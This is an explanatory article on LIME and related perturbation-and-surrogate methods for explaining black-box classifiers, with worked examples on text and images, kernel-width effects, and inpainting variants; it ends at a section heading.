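# Explaining black-box models by perturbing inputs and fitting surrogate models: LIME and related methods

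## Perturbation, surrogate models, and why tools combine them

Machine-learning models often return a prediction with no indication of what in the input produced it. One family of tools explains such predictions without examining the model's internals. These tools alter the input, record how the prediction changes, fit a much simpler model to the results, and take the explanation from that simpler model. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016.

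People want such explanations partly because a model can be right for a bad reason. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe an image classifier that won a well-known competition and recognized horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Its test scores did not reveal this, and the organizers missed the watermarks for years.

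### The basic terms and a two-word example

In this field, a black box is a model that an explanation tool uses only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The model may be a deep neural network that nobody can follow or a simple formula on someone else's server. The tool is called "model-agnostic" because it treats both the same way.

An interpretable feature is a unit that the explanation refers to. In text, this is usually a word. In photographs, a single pixel means little to a person, so tools use patches, usually superpixels, which *Inpainting Insights* (2026) defines as groups of pixels with similar properties. A perturbed input is a copy of the original in which some features are missing or replaced. A mask marks each feature as kept (1) or as removed or replaced (0). An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to the output.

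In an invented example, a film review contains the words "not" and "good", and a black box returns the probability that the review is positive. The rest of the review stays fixed, so there are four possible masks.

| "not" | "good" | Mask | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| kept | removed | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| removed | kept | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| kept | kept | (1, 1) | 0.2 |

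"Good" alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, "not" alone lowers it to 0.4, and the two together lower it to 0.2. No pair of separate contributions can produce all three results. Adding the two separate effects to the starting value gives 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, but the black box returns 0.2. The difference of −0.6 is an interaction, the effect of the two words together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

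An explanation of why this one review scored 0.2 is local. A global explanation covers the model's behavior in general, for instance which words move its output across all reviews. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) make the same distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Global explanations are better for finding a systematic bias, but Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) point out in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that they require relating all of a model's predictions to each other, and that most people settle for explaining cases one by one. A local explanation, however, may not hold for other inputs. The word "good" could receive a very different number in a review that says "good fun" than it does in this one.

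### Removing one word at a time

The simplest way to use perturbation needs no second model. Remove one feature, record the change, put it back, and go on to the next. If u stands for the black box's output, the attribution of a feature is

u(everything kept) − u(everything except that feature).

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gives this definition for words and calls it leave-one-out. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) had already applied the idea to words, phrases, and the hidden units inside a network, and used cases where removal improved a decision to analyze errors. Occlusion, the equivalent for images, slides a gray square across the picture and records where the score drops.

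For the review, "not" receives 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and "good" receives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The negative score for "good" is correct in a narrow sense, because removing "good" while "not" remains raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.4. But "good" is strongly positive when "not" is absent, and the method doesn't detect this because it never removes both words at once. The two attributions also sum to −0.9, although the two words together moved the output by only −0.3.

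Removing inputs one at a time fails worse when the inputs are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either value is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so the method gives both values zero importance, although nothing else produced the result. The same can happen with a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful" if either word is enough for a high score.

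They solve this by looking at every subset of the values. When both values are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being true. Knowing either value, or both, raises that chance to 1. The total gain is 1/4, and since the two values play identical roles, each receives 1/8.

The blind spot also appears in trained models. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting network on artificial data in which two features were equally noisy copies of one signal. They measured how much accuracy the network lost when they removed both copies, and what share of that loss each method assigned to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, one-at-a-time removal accounted for 50% of the loss, averaged over ten runs. A method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features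 could be added, accounted for 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the figures were 84% and 72% respectively, with spreads too wide to distinguish the two methods.

The result is half, rather than zero as in the logical example, because a network that averages two copies of a feature keeps half the signal when one is removed. Its error is then half of what it would be with both removed, and its squared error, the measure in this experiment, is a quarter. The two separate effects therefore add up to half the joint effect. Redundancy hides the features' importance completely when either suffices alone, but only partly when the model spreads its reliance over both. The size of the effect also depends on the units being scored. Zhao and colleagues scored single time steps, and the pattern changed when they treated each feature's whole history as one unit.

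Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group. One-at-a-time removal is attractive because it needs few perturbed inputs. Ten features need only ten, while testing every subset needs 1,024, and that number doubles with each additional feature.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

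The second mechanism can also be used alone. Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most students are built to be small and fast. For example, a developer might train a compact network to imitate a large one so that it will run on a phone. Engineers similarly train fast models to imitate slow simulations, such as those of air flowing over a wing, when each run takes hours and they need thousands of runs. A student of this kind can be as opaque as its teacher, provided it is accurate and fast, because nobody has to understand it.

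A student model built for people to read must be simple enough to follow, so it is typically a short list of coefficients or a shallow decision tree. The teacher still makes the actual predictions. Rahman and colleagues use "distillation" for this second kind, in which a separate "transparent box" model exposes what guides the original. In explanation research, such a student is called a surrogate. An early example is TREPAN, which extracted a decision tree from a neural network. Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, or how closely their outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs, and their speed hardly matters.

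Training a readable student on the teacher's outputs for ten thousand ordinary reviews creates two problems. First, if reviewers nearly always write "superb" and "wonderful" together, the data contain few cases that separate the effects of the two words, and the student may divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily. Mumuni and Mumuni note that the coefficients of linear models in general become an unreliable guide to each feature's contribution when features are correlated. Second, a simple student cannot match a complicated teacher on every input. For example, a linear model with one coefficient per word must give "good" the same weight in "good fun" and "not good".

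### What the combination adds

Perturbation can supply the training data that ordinary reviews lack. The tool removes several words at once, in many combinations, so "superb" appears without "wonderful" as often as the tool's designer likes. Because all the perturbed inputs derive from one review, the surrogate has to match the black box only near that review. The fitted surrogate, in turn, condenses the black box's responses into a few numbers. A review of a hundred words has about 10³⁰ masks, and even a thousand sampled responses are too many for a person to read.

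For the "not good" review the surrogate might be

g = b₀ + b₁ · not + b₂ · good,

where "not" and "good" stand for the 1s and 0s of the mask. Fitting it means choosing the three b's that make the weighted sum of squared differences between g and the black box's output as small as possible. If all four masks count equally, the result is b₀ = 0.65, b₁ = −0.4 and b₂ = +0.1. "Not" pulls the output down strongly and "good" pushes it up a little, because each coefficient averages the word's effect with and without the other word present. The same fit applied to "1 OR 1" gives each value 1/8, the answer that Štrumbelj and Kononenko obtained from all the subsets, where one-at-a-time removal found nothing.

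The weights can completely change the explanation. Covert and colleagues proved that removing one feature at a time is equivalent to fitting a surrogate of this kind with all the weight on the full input and the copies that lack a single feature. Putting all the weight instead on the empty input and the copies that keep a single feature gives each feature's effect on its own.

| Masks that carry weight | "not" | "good" | Error of the surrogate |
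|---|---|---|---|
| Both words; one word removed | −0.7 | −0.2 | Gives 1.1 with neither word (black box: 0.5) |
| Neither word; one word kept | −0.1 | +0.4 | Gives 0.8 with both words (black box: 0.2) |
| All four, equally | −0.4 | +0.1 | Off by 0.15 on every mask |

The black box and its four outputs are the same in all three rows, yet the contribution of "good" comes out negative, strongly positive or slightly positive. The first surrogate returns a "probability" above 1 for the mask left out of its fit. None of the three can represent the interaction of −0.6, because they only add up separate contributions. Equal weighting spreads the resulting error evenly across the four masks but doesn't remove it.

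### Where surveys put LIME

Surveys of explanation methods disagree about how to classify LIME. Samek and Müller discuss it under surrogates and put occlusion in a separate group of methods that use local perturbations. Rahman and colleagues place LIME and the related method SHAP under distillation because both need a separate interpretable model, though they concede that both could also count as perturbation-based. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of object detection, classifies LIME as perturbation-based, along with RISE, which averages the black box's output over many random masks and fits no surrogate. Mumuni and Mumuni sort methods by scope and access instead, and label LIME "local" and "model-agnostic".

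The disagreement is about how to classify LIME, which perturbs inputs to collect evidence and then fits a surrogate model to summarize it. A scheme that allows only one label per method has to favor one step over the other.

Covert and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the steps separately. In their framework, three choices specify an explanation: how the method removes features, which model behavior it examines (such as the prediction or its error), and how it summarizes each feature's influence. They describe 26 existing methods this way. Occlusion and the image version of LIME, for example, both overwrite parts of the picture with a fixed value and examine the prediction. They differ mainly in how they summarize influence, since occlusion subtracts one prediction from another and LIME fits an additive model. The researchers also built more than 60 new methods by mixing the choices.

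### The choices every such tool makes

It helps to divide the work of tools that fit a surrogate further, into features, perturbations, weights, surrogate class and how the result is read.

The choice of features can settle a question before any fitting starts. If the tool treats "not good" as one feature, the review has a single attribution of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This removes the puzzle about "good", but also any information about the separate words.

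Perturbing an input requires choosing what replaces a removed feature, which masks to try, and how many. A tool can delete a word or replace it with a blank. In an image, it can paint a patch gray, blur it, or have a generative model fill it with something plausible. The black box's output can depend on which replacement is used. In tests on weather, transformer-temperature and exchange-rate forecasts, the Shapley-based rankings of Zhao and colleagues beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs when the researchers replaced deleted values with averages. The advantage did not persist when they used values inferred from the remaining data. Another concern is perturbation validity, which is whether the altered inputs are possible and resemble the inputs the explanation is supposed to cover. A photograph full of gray holes may be unlike anything in the black box's training data.

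Weights usually come from a kernel, a rule that gives perturbed inputs near the original more influence on the fit. The kernel width sets how quickly that influence falls with distance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats LIME as a class of methods because each combination of kernel and mask distribution defines another member, with its own attributions. The same taxonomy describes MAPLE, which uses real training examples instead of artificial perturbations and determines which ones count as near with an ensemble of decision trees.

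Most of the work on LIME variants has gone into the choice of surrogate class, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). Linear models and decision trees are common, and *ConceptSMILE* (2026) lists a quadratic version, QLIME, among the alternatives. A richer class can fix the "not good" fit. With one extra term for the two words together, the surrogate becomes 0.5 − 0.1 · not + 0.4 · good − 0.6 · (not and good), which matches all four rows exactly. But ten words have 45 pairs, so the surrogate would have 55 coefficients and no longer be easy to read.

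The explanation can be read almost directly from a linear surrogate, because its coefficients serve as the attributions. Many tools show only the largest few coefficients, or add a penalty during fitting that pushes small ones to zero. If the surrogate is a tree, a tool can instead turn the path that the input follows into a rule.

Recent reviews suggest that these settings matter a lot in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that LIME is highly sensitive to how the user divides the tissue image into patches, to kernel width and to perturbation design, and that this limits its use in the field. It recommends repeating the procedure and comparing the rankings to check stability, and making sure that the perturbed tissue still looks like tissue.

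## LIME on text: fitting a linear surrogate to a document classifier

A document classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME as a general method and then applied it to document classifiers. Text is the easiest case to follow because the input can be perturbed by deleting words.

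### The algorithm

The user gives LIME a document, a black-box classifier, the number N of perturbed copies to make, and the maximum number K of words in the explanation.

1. It lists the d distinct words of the document. The mask of the unaltered document is a row of d ones.
2. It draws a random number, deletes that many randomly chosen words, and writes down the mask of the result. It repeats this until it has N copies, some nearly intact and others nearly empty.
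3. It sends every copy to the black box and records the probability of the label in question.
4. It gives every copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. It chooses the K words that best account for the recorded probabilities.
6. It fits a linear surrogate on those K words by weighted least squares and returns the coefficients.

The black box may use quantities that people can't interpret, such as embeddings, the lists of numbers by which neural networks represent words, but the surrogate's only inputs are the ones and zeros of the masks. The time needed to produce an explanation depends on N and on how quickly the black box makes predictions, not on the amount of its training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop.

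Because step 2 only deletes words, the explanation can refer only to words in the document. If a review scores low because it lacks any word of praise, deleting words cannot reveal this. Perturbation validity is also a problem, since a review with half its words deleted at random seldom resembles one a reviewer would write. Some later tools therefore use fluent rewrites instead of deletions.

### The objective and the loss

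Ribeiro and colleagues state the general problem as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

x is the document and f is the black box, so f(x) is the probability that the black box returns for one label. (With several labels, LIME explains each separately.) G is the class of surrogates the user is willing to read, for example all linear models or all shallow decision trees, and g is one member of G. The kernel πₓ weights each perturbed copy by its closeness to x. L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g), which is what "argmin" means.

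For text, the surrogate is linear and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over all the perturbed copies. For each copy, z′ is the mask and z is the text left after the deletions, so the black box receives z and the surrogate receives z′. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy's weight is 1 at distance zero, about 0.37 at distance σ, and about 0.02 at 2σ.

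For text, the complexity term Ω(g) sets a hard limit of K words. It is zero if at most K words have nonzero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and a document of 100 words contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on the Lasso, a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A large enough penalty makes every coefficient zero. As the penalty decreases, words gain nonzero coefficients, and LIME uses this path to pick K of them. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the chosen words, so LIME refits them by least squares without it.

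### What the released software does

Most people who use LIME use its official Python package, which departs from the paper in several ways. According to the documentation, the package's default method of choosing words depends on the length of the explanation. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, each time taking the word that improves the fit most. For a longer explanation (the default is ten words), it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It uses the Lasso path, the paper's method, only if the user selects it.

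The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this penalty hardly matters, because the fit sums squared errors over 5,000 copies (the package's default) but sums the penalty over only the few dozen distinct words of a typical document. The fit also includes an intercept, which the paper's formula for the linear surrogate leaves out.

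By default, the package treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, so deleting "good" deletes every "good" in the review. The documentation advises changing this setting only for classifiers that use word order, as most current language models do. For these models, the package can treat each occurrence as a separate feature and replace it with a placeholder instead of deleting it.

The paper suggests cosine distance for text, and the package adopts it, but measures it between masks and not between texts. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If a copy has lost a share t of its words, its distance from the original is 1 − √(1 − t), and Mardaoui and Garreau derive the weight

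ψ(t) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)).

The kernel width is ν here, and its default is 0.25. (The package multiplies distances by 100, so its documentation gives the default as 25.) The formula yields these weights:

| Share of words deleted | Width 0.1 | Width 0.25 (default) | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | below 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

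The distance between a copy and the original depends only on how many words were deleted, so deleting "not" from a review counts the same as deleting "the". The default neighborhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. In a long document, where every number of deletions is equally likely, copies missing up to a tenth of their words carry only about a fifth of the total weight, and copies missing more than half carry nearly a fifth.

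### Fitting "not good" by hand

We can fit the linear surrogate for the two-word review from the previous section by hand. The black box returns 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.9 with "good" alone and 0.2 with both. If the four masks have equal weight, each word's coefficient is the black box's mean output over the masks that keep the word minus its mean output over the masks that remove it.

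- "not": (0.4 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4
- "good": (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1

The intercept is the overall mean of 0.5 minus half of each coefficient, or 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.65. The surrogate therefore gives 0.65 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.35 for the full review, compared with 0.2 from the black box.

Now let the kernel narrow. The mask that lacks both words is the farthest from the original, so its weight vanishes first. Three masks remain, and a surrogate with three numbers can match them exactly:

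- both words: b₀ + b₁ + b₂ = 0.2
- "not" only: b₀ + b₁ = 0.4
- "good" only: b₀ + b₂ = 0.9

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b₂ = −0.2 for "good", and subtracting the third from the first gives b₁ = −0.7 for "not".

"Good" changes sign because its single coefficient averages two effects, +0.4 when "not" is absent and −0.2 when "not" is present. With equal weights, each effect counts for half. In the narrow fit, only the effect with "not" present counts. The coefficient becomes negative when that effect carries more than two thirds of the weight. Both fits are correct, but the narrow fit describes what "good" does in the review as it stands, while the equal-weight fit describes its average effect across random fragments of the review.

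The package reports a fidelity score with each explanation, the R² of the surrogate on the weighted copies, where 1 means a perfect match. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users such an estimate, since a black box that is strongly nonlinear near the document may have no faithful linear explanation. The score is useful as a warning, but it can't be used to choose the kernel width. The equal-weight surrogate has an R² of about 0.65. The narrow-kernel surrogate has an R² of 1 because the only mask it gets wrong, the empty one, no longer counts.

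### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known use of LIME on text exposed a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell apart messages from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism, by the words in each message. The messages came from a standard collection called 20 Newsgroups, and the classifier was right on 94% of those held out from training.

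LIME's explanation for one message prominently featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The researchers found "Posting" in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same headers, so the shortcut worked there too and the accuracy figure did not reveal it. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

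To measure the damage, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The classifier got 57.3% of them right, when guessing would get about 50%. They also trained a version from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. It did worse on the held-out newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. (The researchers also tested whether people could make the right choice from the explanations, using a procedure that selects representative examples to show them.)

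LIME's role here was to suggest where to look. The explanation covered a single message, and "Posting" is missing from 78% of the training messages, so that word alone cannot account for an accuracy of 94%. The count in the training data showed that the pattern was general, and the outside web pages showed that it was harmful. Neither check needed LIME, but without the explanation there would have been little reason to count that particular word. The surrogate's coefficients could also have been slightly wrong, since they only had to put suspicious words at the top of a list.

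### Testing LIME on models with known answers

Checking whether an explanation is correct normally requires knowing what the model relies on, which is unknown for a black box. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models that are already interpretable. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and of DVDs, with 2,000 reviews of each split into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They limited the models so that no prediction could depend on more than ten words. LIME then explained every test prediction as though the model were a black box, using 15,000 perturbed copies and K set to 10. The researchers measured recall, the proportion of words used by the model that also appeared in the explanation.

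LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which keeps deleting the most influential word until the prediction changes, did substantially worse on the decision trees. Deleting one word often has no effect on a tree's output, just as hiding one value has no effect in the "1 OR 1" example.

Recall measures only whether LIME lists the words the model used, so extra words don't lower it. If a model used four words and LIME listed those four with six irrelevant ones, recall would still be 100%. Recall also doesn't depend on the sign or size of the coefficients. In the "not good" review, the fit that gives "good" +0.1 and the fit that gives it −0.2 would both have 100% recall, because both list the two words. The models were also simple by design, and a logistic regression on a handful of words is close to the linear form that LIME fits.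 The researchers tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation, so the figure doesn't describe the package's defaults. High recall here is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant words when a few words determine the prediction, but weak evidence that it does so for a neural network that draws on hundreds of them.

Another experiment in the same paper does use the coefficients. The researchers declared a random quarter of all words untrustworthy and recorded whether each black box changed its prediction when those words were removed. They then tried to forecast the change by removing the same words from LIME's surrogate. For all four types of black box and both sets of reviews, LIME's forecasts were more accurate than those from three alternatives. However, two of the alternatives supply no coefficients, so the researchers had to use a much cruder rule for them, distrusting a prediction whenever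 any untrustworthy word appeared in the explanation. Also, a forecast based on coefficients is correct as long as their sum falls on the correct side of a threshold.

### What the coefficients settle on

Mardaoui and Garreau mathematically analyzed the size and sign of the coefficients under the package's default procedure for text, leaving out the step that selects K words. They proved that as the number of copies with random deletions grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the black box, the document and the kernel width, and they derived a formula for those values.

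How soon it does so is less clear. The number of copies required by Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000 copies. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that far fewer copies are enough, and their experiments support this. Across 100 runs with default settings, on reviews of about 30 distinct words, the coefficients clustered around the formula's predicted values.

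The formula is easiest to interpret when the document is long and the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. The coefficient of a word is then about three times the difference between the black box's average output over the copies that keep that word and the mean of these averages over all words in the document. A word gets a large coefficient if the output is unusually high when the word is kept.

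The subtraction is necessary because words tend to be kept together. A copy with few deletions keeps nearly everything, so one word's presence makes the others more likely to be present. For example, suppose a black box returns 1 if a review contains "food" and 0 otherwise. Among the copies that keep "food", the average output is 1. Among those that keep some irrelevant word, "food" is also present two thirds of the time, so the average is 2/3, although the irrelevant word has no effect. Three times the difference correctly gives "food" a coefficient of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and the irrelevant words 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0.

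The limiting coefficients are also linear in the model, so if a black box is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees, apart from sampling noise. This need not hold once the software keeps only K words, since it may keep different words for the forest than for a given tree. Mardaoui and Garreau use linearity to work out what LIME returns for small trees, including one that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a wide kernel and a long review, their formula gives about 0.7 for "food", which is enough on its own to make the tree output 1, and about 0.2 for each of the other two words, which have to appear together. The coefficients for all other words are near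 zero.

For a linear black box, one might expect LIME to return the model's own coefficients. It comes close, but with an extra factor. Mardaoui and Garreau assume that the classifier receives the document in a standard form called TF-IDF, which gives each word a value that rises with its frequency in the document and falls with its frequency in other documents. The values are then scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If λ is the linear model's coefficient for a word and φ is the word's TF-IDF value in the original document, LIME's coefficient is approximately

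1.36 · λ · φ.

The product λφ is the word's actual contribution to the output. The factor of 1.36 is a side effect of scaling the values so that their squares sum to 1. When LIME deletes words, this scaling raises the values of the remaining words, so each seems to contribute more than it does in the full document. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so the ranking and signs of the coefficients are correct and only their sizes are inflated. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a document in which no word dominates, but the coefficients matched it closely in experiments at the default width.

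These results are reassuring about black boxes that add up separate contributions or that check for a few words. Kernel width causes more trouble when words interact. The formula can also be applied to "not good", if the two words now sit in a long review whose other words have no effect:

| Kernel width | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.25 (default) | −0.48 | +0.02 |
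| 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| Approaching zero | −0.70 | −0.20 |

The two extremes reproduce the fits done by hand. At the default width, "good" is almost exactly neutral, and it turns negative at a width of about 0.21. A user who saw only the default explanation would conclude that the word hardly matters, when its two opposite effects nearly cancel.

Mardaoui and Garreau found the same reversal in an explanation of a real document. The coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive at any width above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of eli5, a separate package with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighborhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues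 (2025) still list locality, fidelity and stability among LIME's main unsolved difficulties.

Refitting the surrogate at several kernel widths takes almost no extra compute, because the black box's outputs can be reused and only the weights change. If the output were a sum of separate contributions from each word, every width would give the same coefficients, given enough perturbed copies of the document. So if a word's coefficient changes sign between a narrow and a wide kernel, by more than sampling noise can explain, this indicates that the word's effect depends on which other words are present.

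## LIME on photographs, and experiments on whether its explanations help people

LIME treats the superpixels of a photograph as it treats the words of a document, so the surrogate has one coefficient per superpixel. Unlike text, a photograph needs an algorithm to divide it into superpixels, and other pixels to replace any superpixel that is removed.

### From pixels to patches

By default, the LIME package draws the patches with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift represents each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for color and two for position, and groups pixels around the places where these points are densest (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The patches follow changes of color, not objects, so a brown dog may share a patch with the brown sofa behind it. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 patches per image on ordinary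 photographs.

The package then makes 1,000 copies of the photograph and, in each copy, keeps or removes every patch with equal probability. The text version chooses the number of deletions at random, so some copies are nearly intact, but nearly intact copies of a photograph are very rare. With 60 patches, about 97% of copies lack between 22 and 38 of them, and only about one copy in 20 billion lacks six or fewer. The kernel still gives more weight to the more complete copies, but it cannot make the fit local when no copy is close to the original. In practice, the explanation describes how the black box responds to pictures with roughly half their content missing.

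Ribeiro and colleagues painted removed patches gray. The package instead fills each patch with its mean color, unless the user chooses a fixed color.

LIME's best-known example is a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Inception, an image classifier from Google, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME explained each label separately by showing the ten patches that counted most in its favor and graying out the rest. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Both kinds of guitar have one, so LIME's developers considered the mistake reasonable and argued that such an explanation can increase trust in a classifier even when its top answer is wrong. However, the highlighted patches only show where the evidence is, not whether the classifier responded to the frets, the strings or the hand-like paw beside them.

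Some predictions depend on a property of the whole photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If LIME fills removed patches with their mean color, every copy stays sepia, so the output barely changes and all the coefficients are close to zero. If it fills them with gray, the output may fall as patches disappear, but the coefficients then spread over the whole picture and don't show that color is the reason. Drawing the patches differently wouldn't help, because the surrogate's only inputs are the presence or absence of patches.

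### What the coefficients tend to

As with text, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and Garreau and Mardaoui derived the formula for photographs. With a very wide kernel it becomes

coefficient of a patch = 2 × (mean output over copies that keep the patch − mean output over all copies).

Because half the copies keep the patch, this equals the mean output with the patch minus the mean output without it, as in the equal-weight fit of "not good".

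The formula shows how segmentation affects the coefficients. Suppose a black box returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise, and LIME fills removed patches with black. If the whole shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape crosses p patches, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1/2 for two patches and 1/16 for five. The coefficients shrink because the black box returns 1 only when all p patches are kept, which happens less often as p grows. A patch that contains a single pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as one that contains most of it.

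This can reverse a ranking, because the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. Suppose the black box adds 1 to its output for a large shape that crosses five patches and 0.2 for a small mark inside another patch. The five patches get about 0.06 each and the mark's patch gets 0.2, so the mark ranks first although it adds only a fifth as much to the output. With coarser patches, the shape would rank first.

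The effect of the replacement is easiest to see in a linear black box, which multiplies each pixel value x by a coefficient λ and adds up the results. At any kernel width, the coefficient of a patch is then

Σ λ · (original pixel value − replacement value), summed over the pixels of the patch.

Suppose a patch has four pixels with values 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and λ is 1 for each. If the replacement is black, the patch gets 3.2. If the replacement is the patch's mean color of 0.8, which is the default, the differences are −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1, and the patch gets zero. The default therefore cannot detect that a model responds to the overall brightness of a patch. With black as the replacement, a patch that is already black gets zero however much the model depends on it.

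Garreau and Mardaoui also used the linear formula to approximate LIME on neural networks. They averaged a network's gradients along a straight path between the photograph and its replacement image and used the result as λ. Each coefficient then becomes a sum of values from integrated gradients, an attribution method that needs access to the network's gradients. They compared the top five patches from LIME and from the approximation by dividing the number of patches both methods chose by the number either chose. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on tiny images, so 20 gradient calculations identified nearly the same patches as LIME's 1,000 queries. For the much larger InceptionV3 on ordinary photographs, the overlap was 0.35, or two to three shared patches out of five, compared with about 0.05 for random choice.

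### Filling the holes with realistic content

A flat patch of color can fail as a replacement because it may be too similar to what it replaces, or because its outline may still reveal the object. In an example from *Inpainting Insights*, a classifier recognized a band-aid, but LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of the eight fixed fills tested, which included black and the mean colors of the patch, the whole image and the neighboring patches.

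The alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible content. An earlier method, LIME-G, used an inpainting network called DeepFill. The new method, LILI, uses a more recent network, LaMa. Quickshift often leaves a thin strip of an object outside its patch, and LaMa is good enough that it can reconstruct the object from that strip. When the researchers removed a patch containing rose hips, LaMa painted them back in. LILI therefore widens each hole by a few pixels to cover the leftover strip.

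The researchers compared the three methods on InceptionV3:

| Method and replacement | Distance from real photographs | Explanation score | Agreement across repeats | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean color | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G, DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.72 | 8.7–9.2 |
| LILI, LaMa | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.85 | 12.1–12.6 |

The first measure compares high-level features of real and perturbed images, and lower is better. LILI's perturbed images are clearly the most realistic, while DeepFill's are less realistic than those filled with flat color. For the explanation score, the researchers cropped each photograph around the highest attributions and gave lower (better) scores to small crops that the classifier still recognized. The table shows the best of four hole widths for each inpainting method.

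LILI's advantage over LIME on this score is modest, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability, and the scores varied far more than that between photographs. The researchers also chose the best width on the same 100 photographs they used for the comparison. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME, probably in part because its fill for a patch depends on which other patches are missing, whereas the mean color LIME uses is always the same.

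Stability also matters when people compare explanations of different models. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied LIME to three models that read lung CT scans. The models' predictions had correlations above 0.99, but their explanations had correlations below 0.26, and the study concludes that the models relied on completely different parts of the image. That may be right, but part of the disagreement could come from LIME itself. Running LIME repeatedly on the same model and scans would show how much its explanations vary even when the model doesn't change.

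### Husky or wolf

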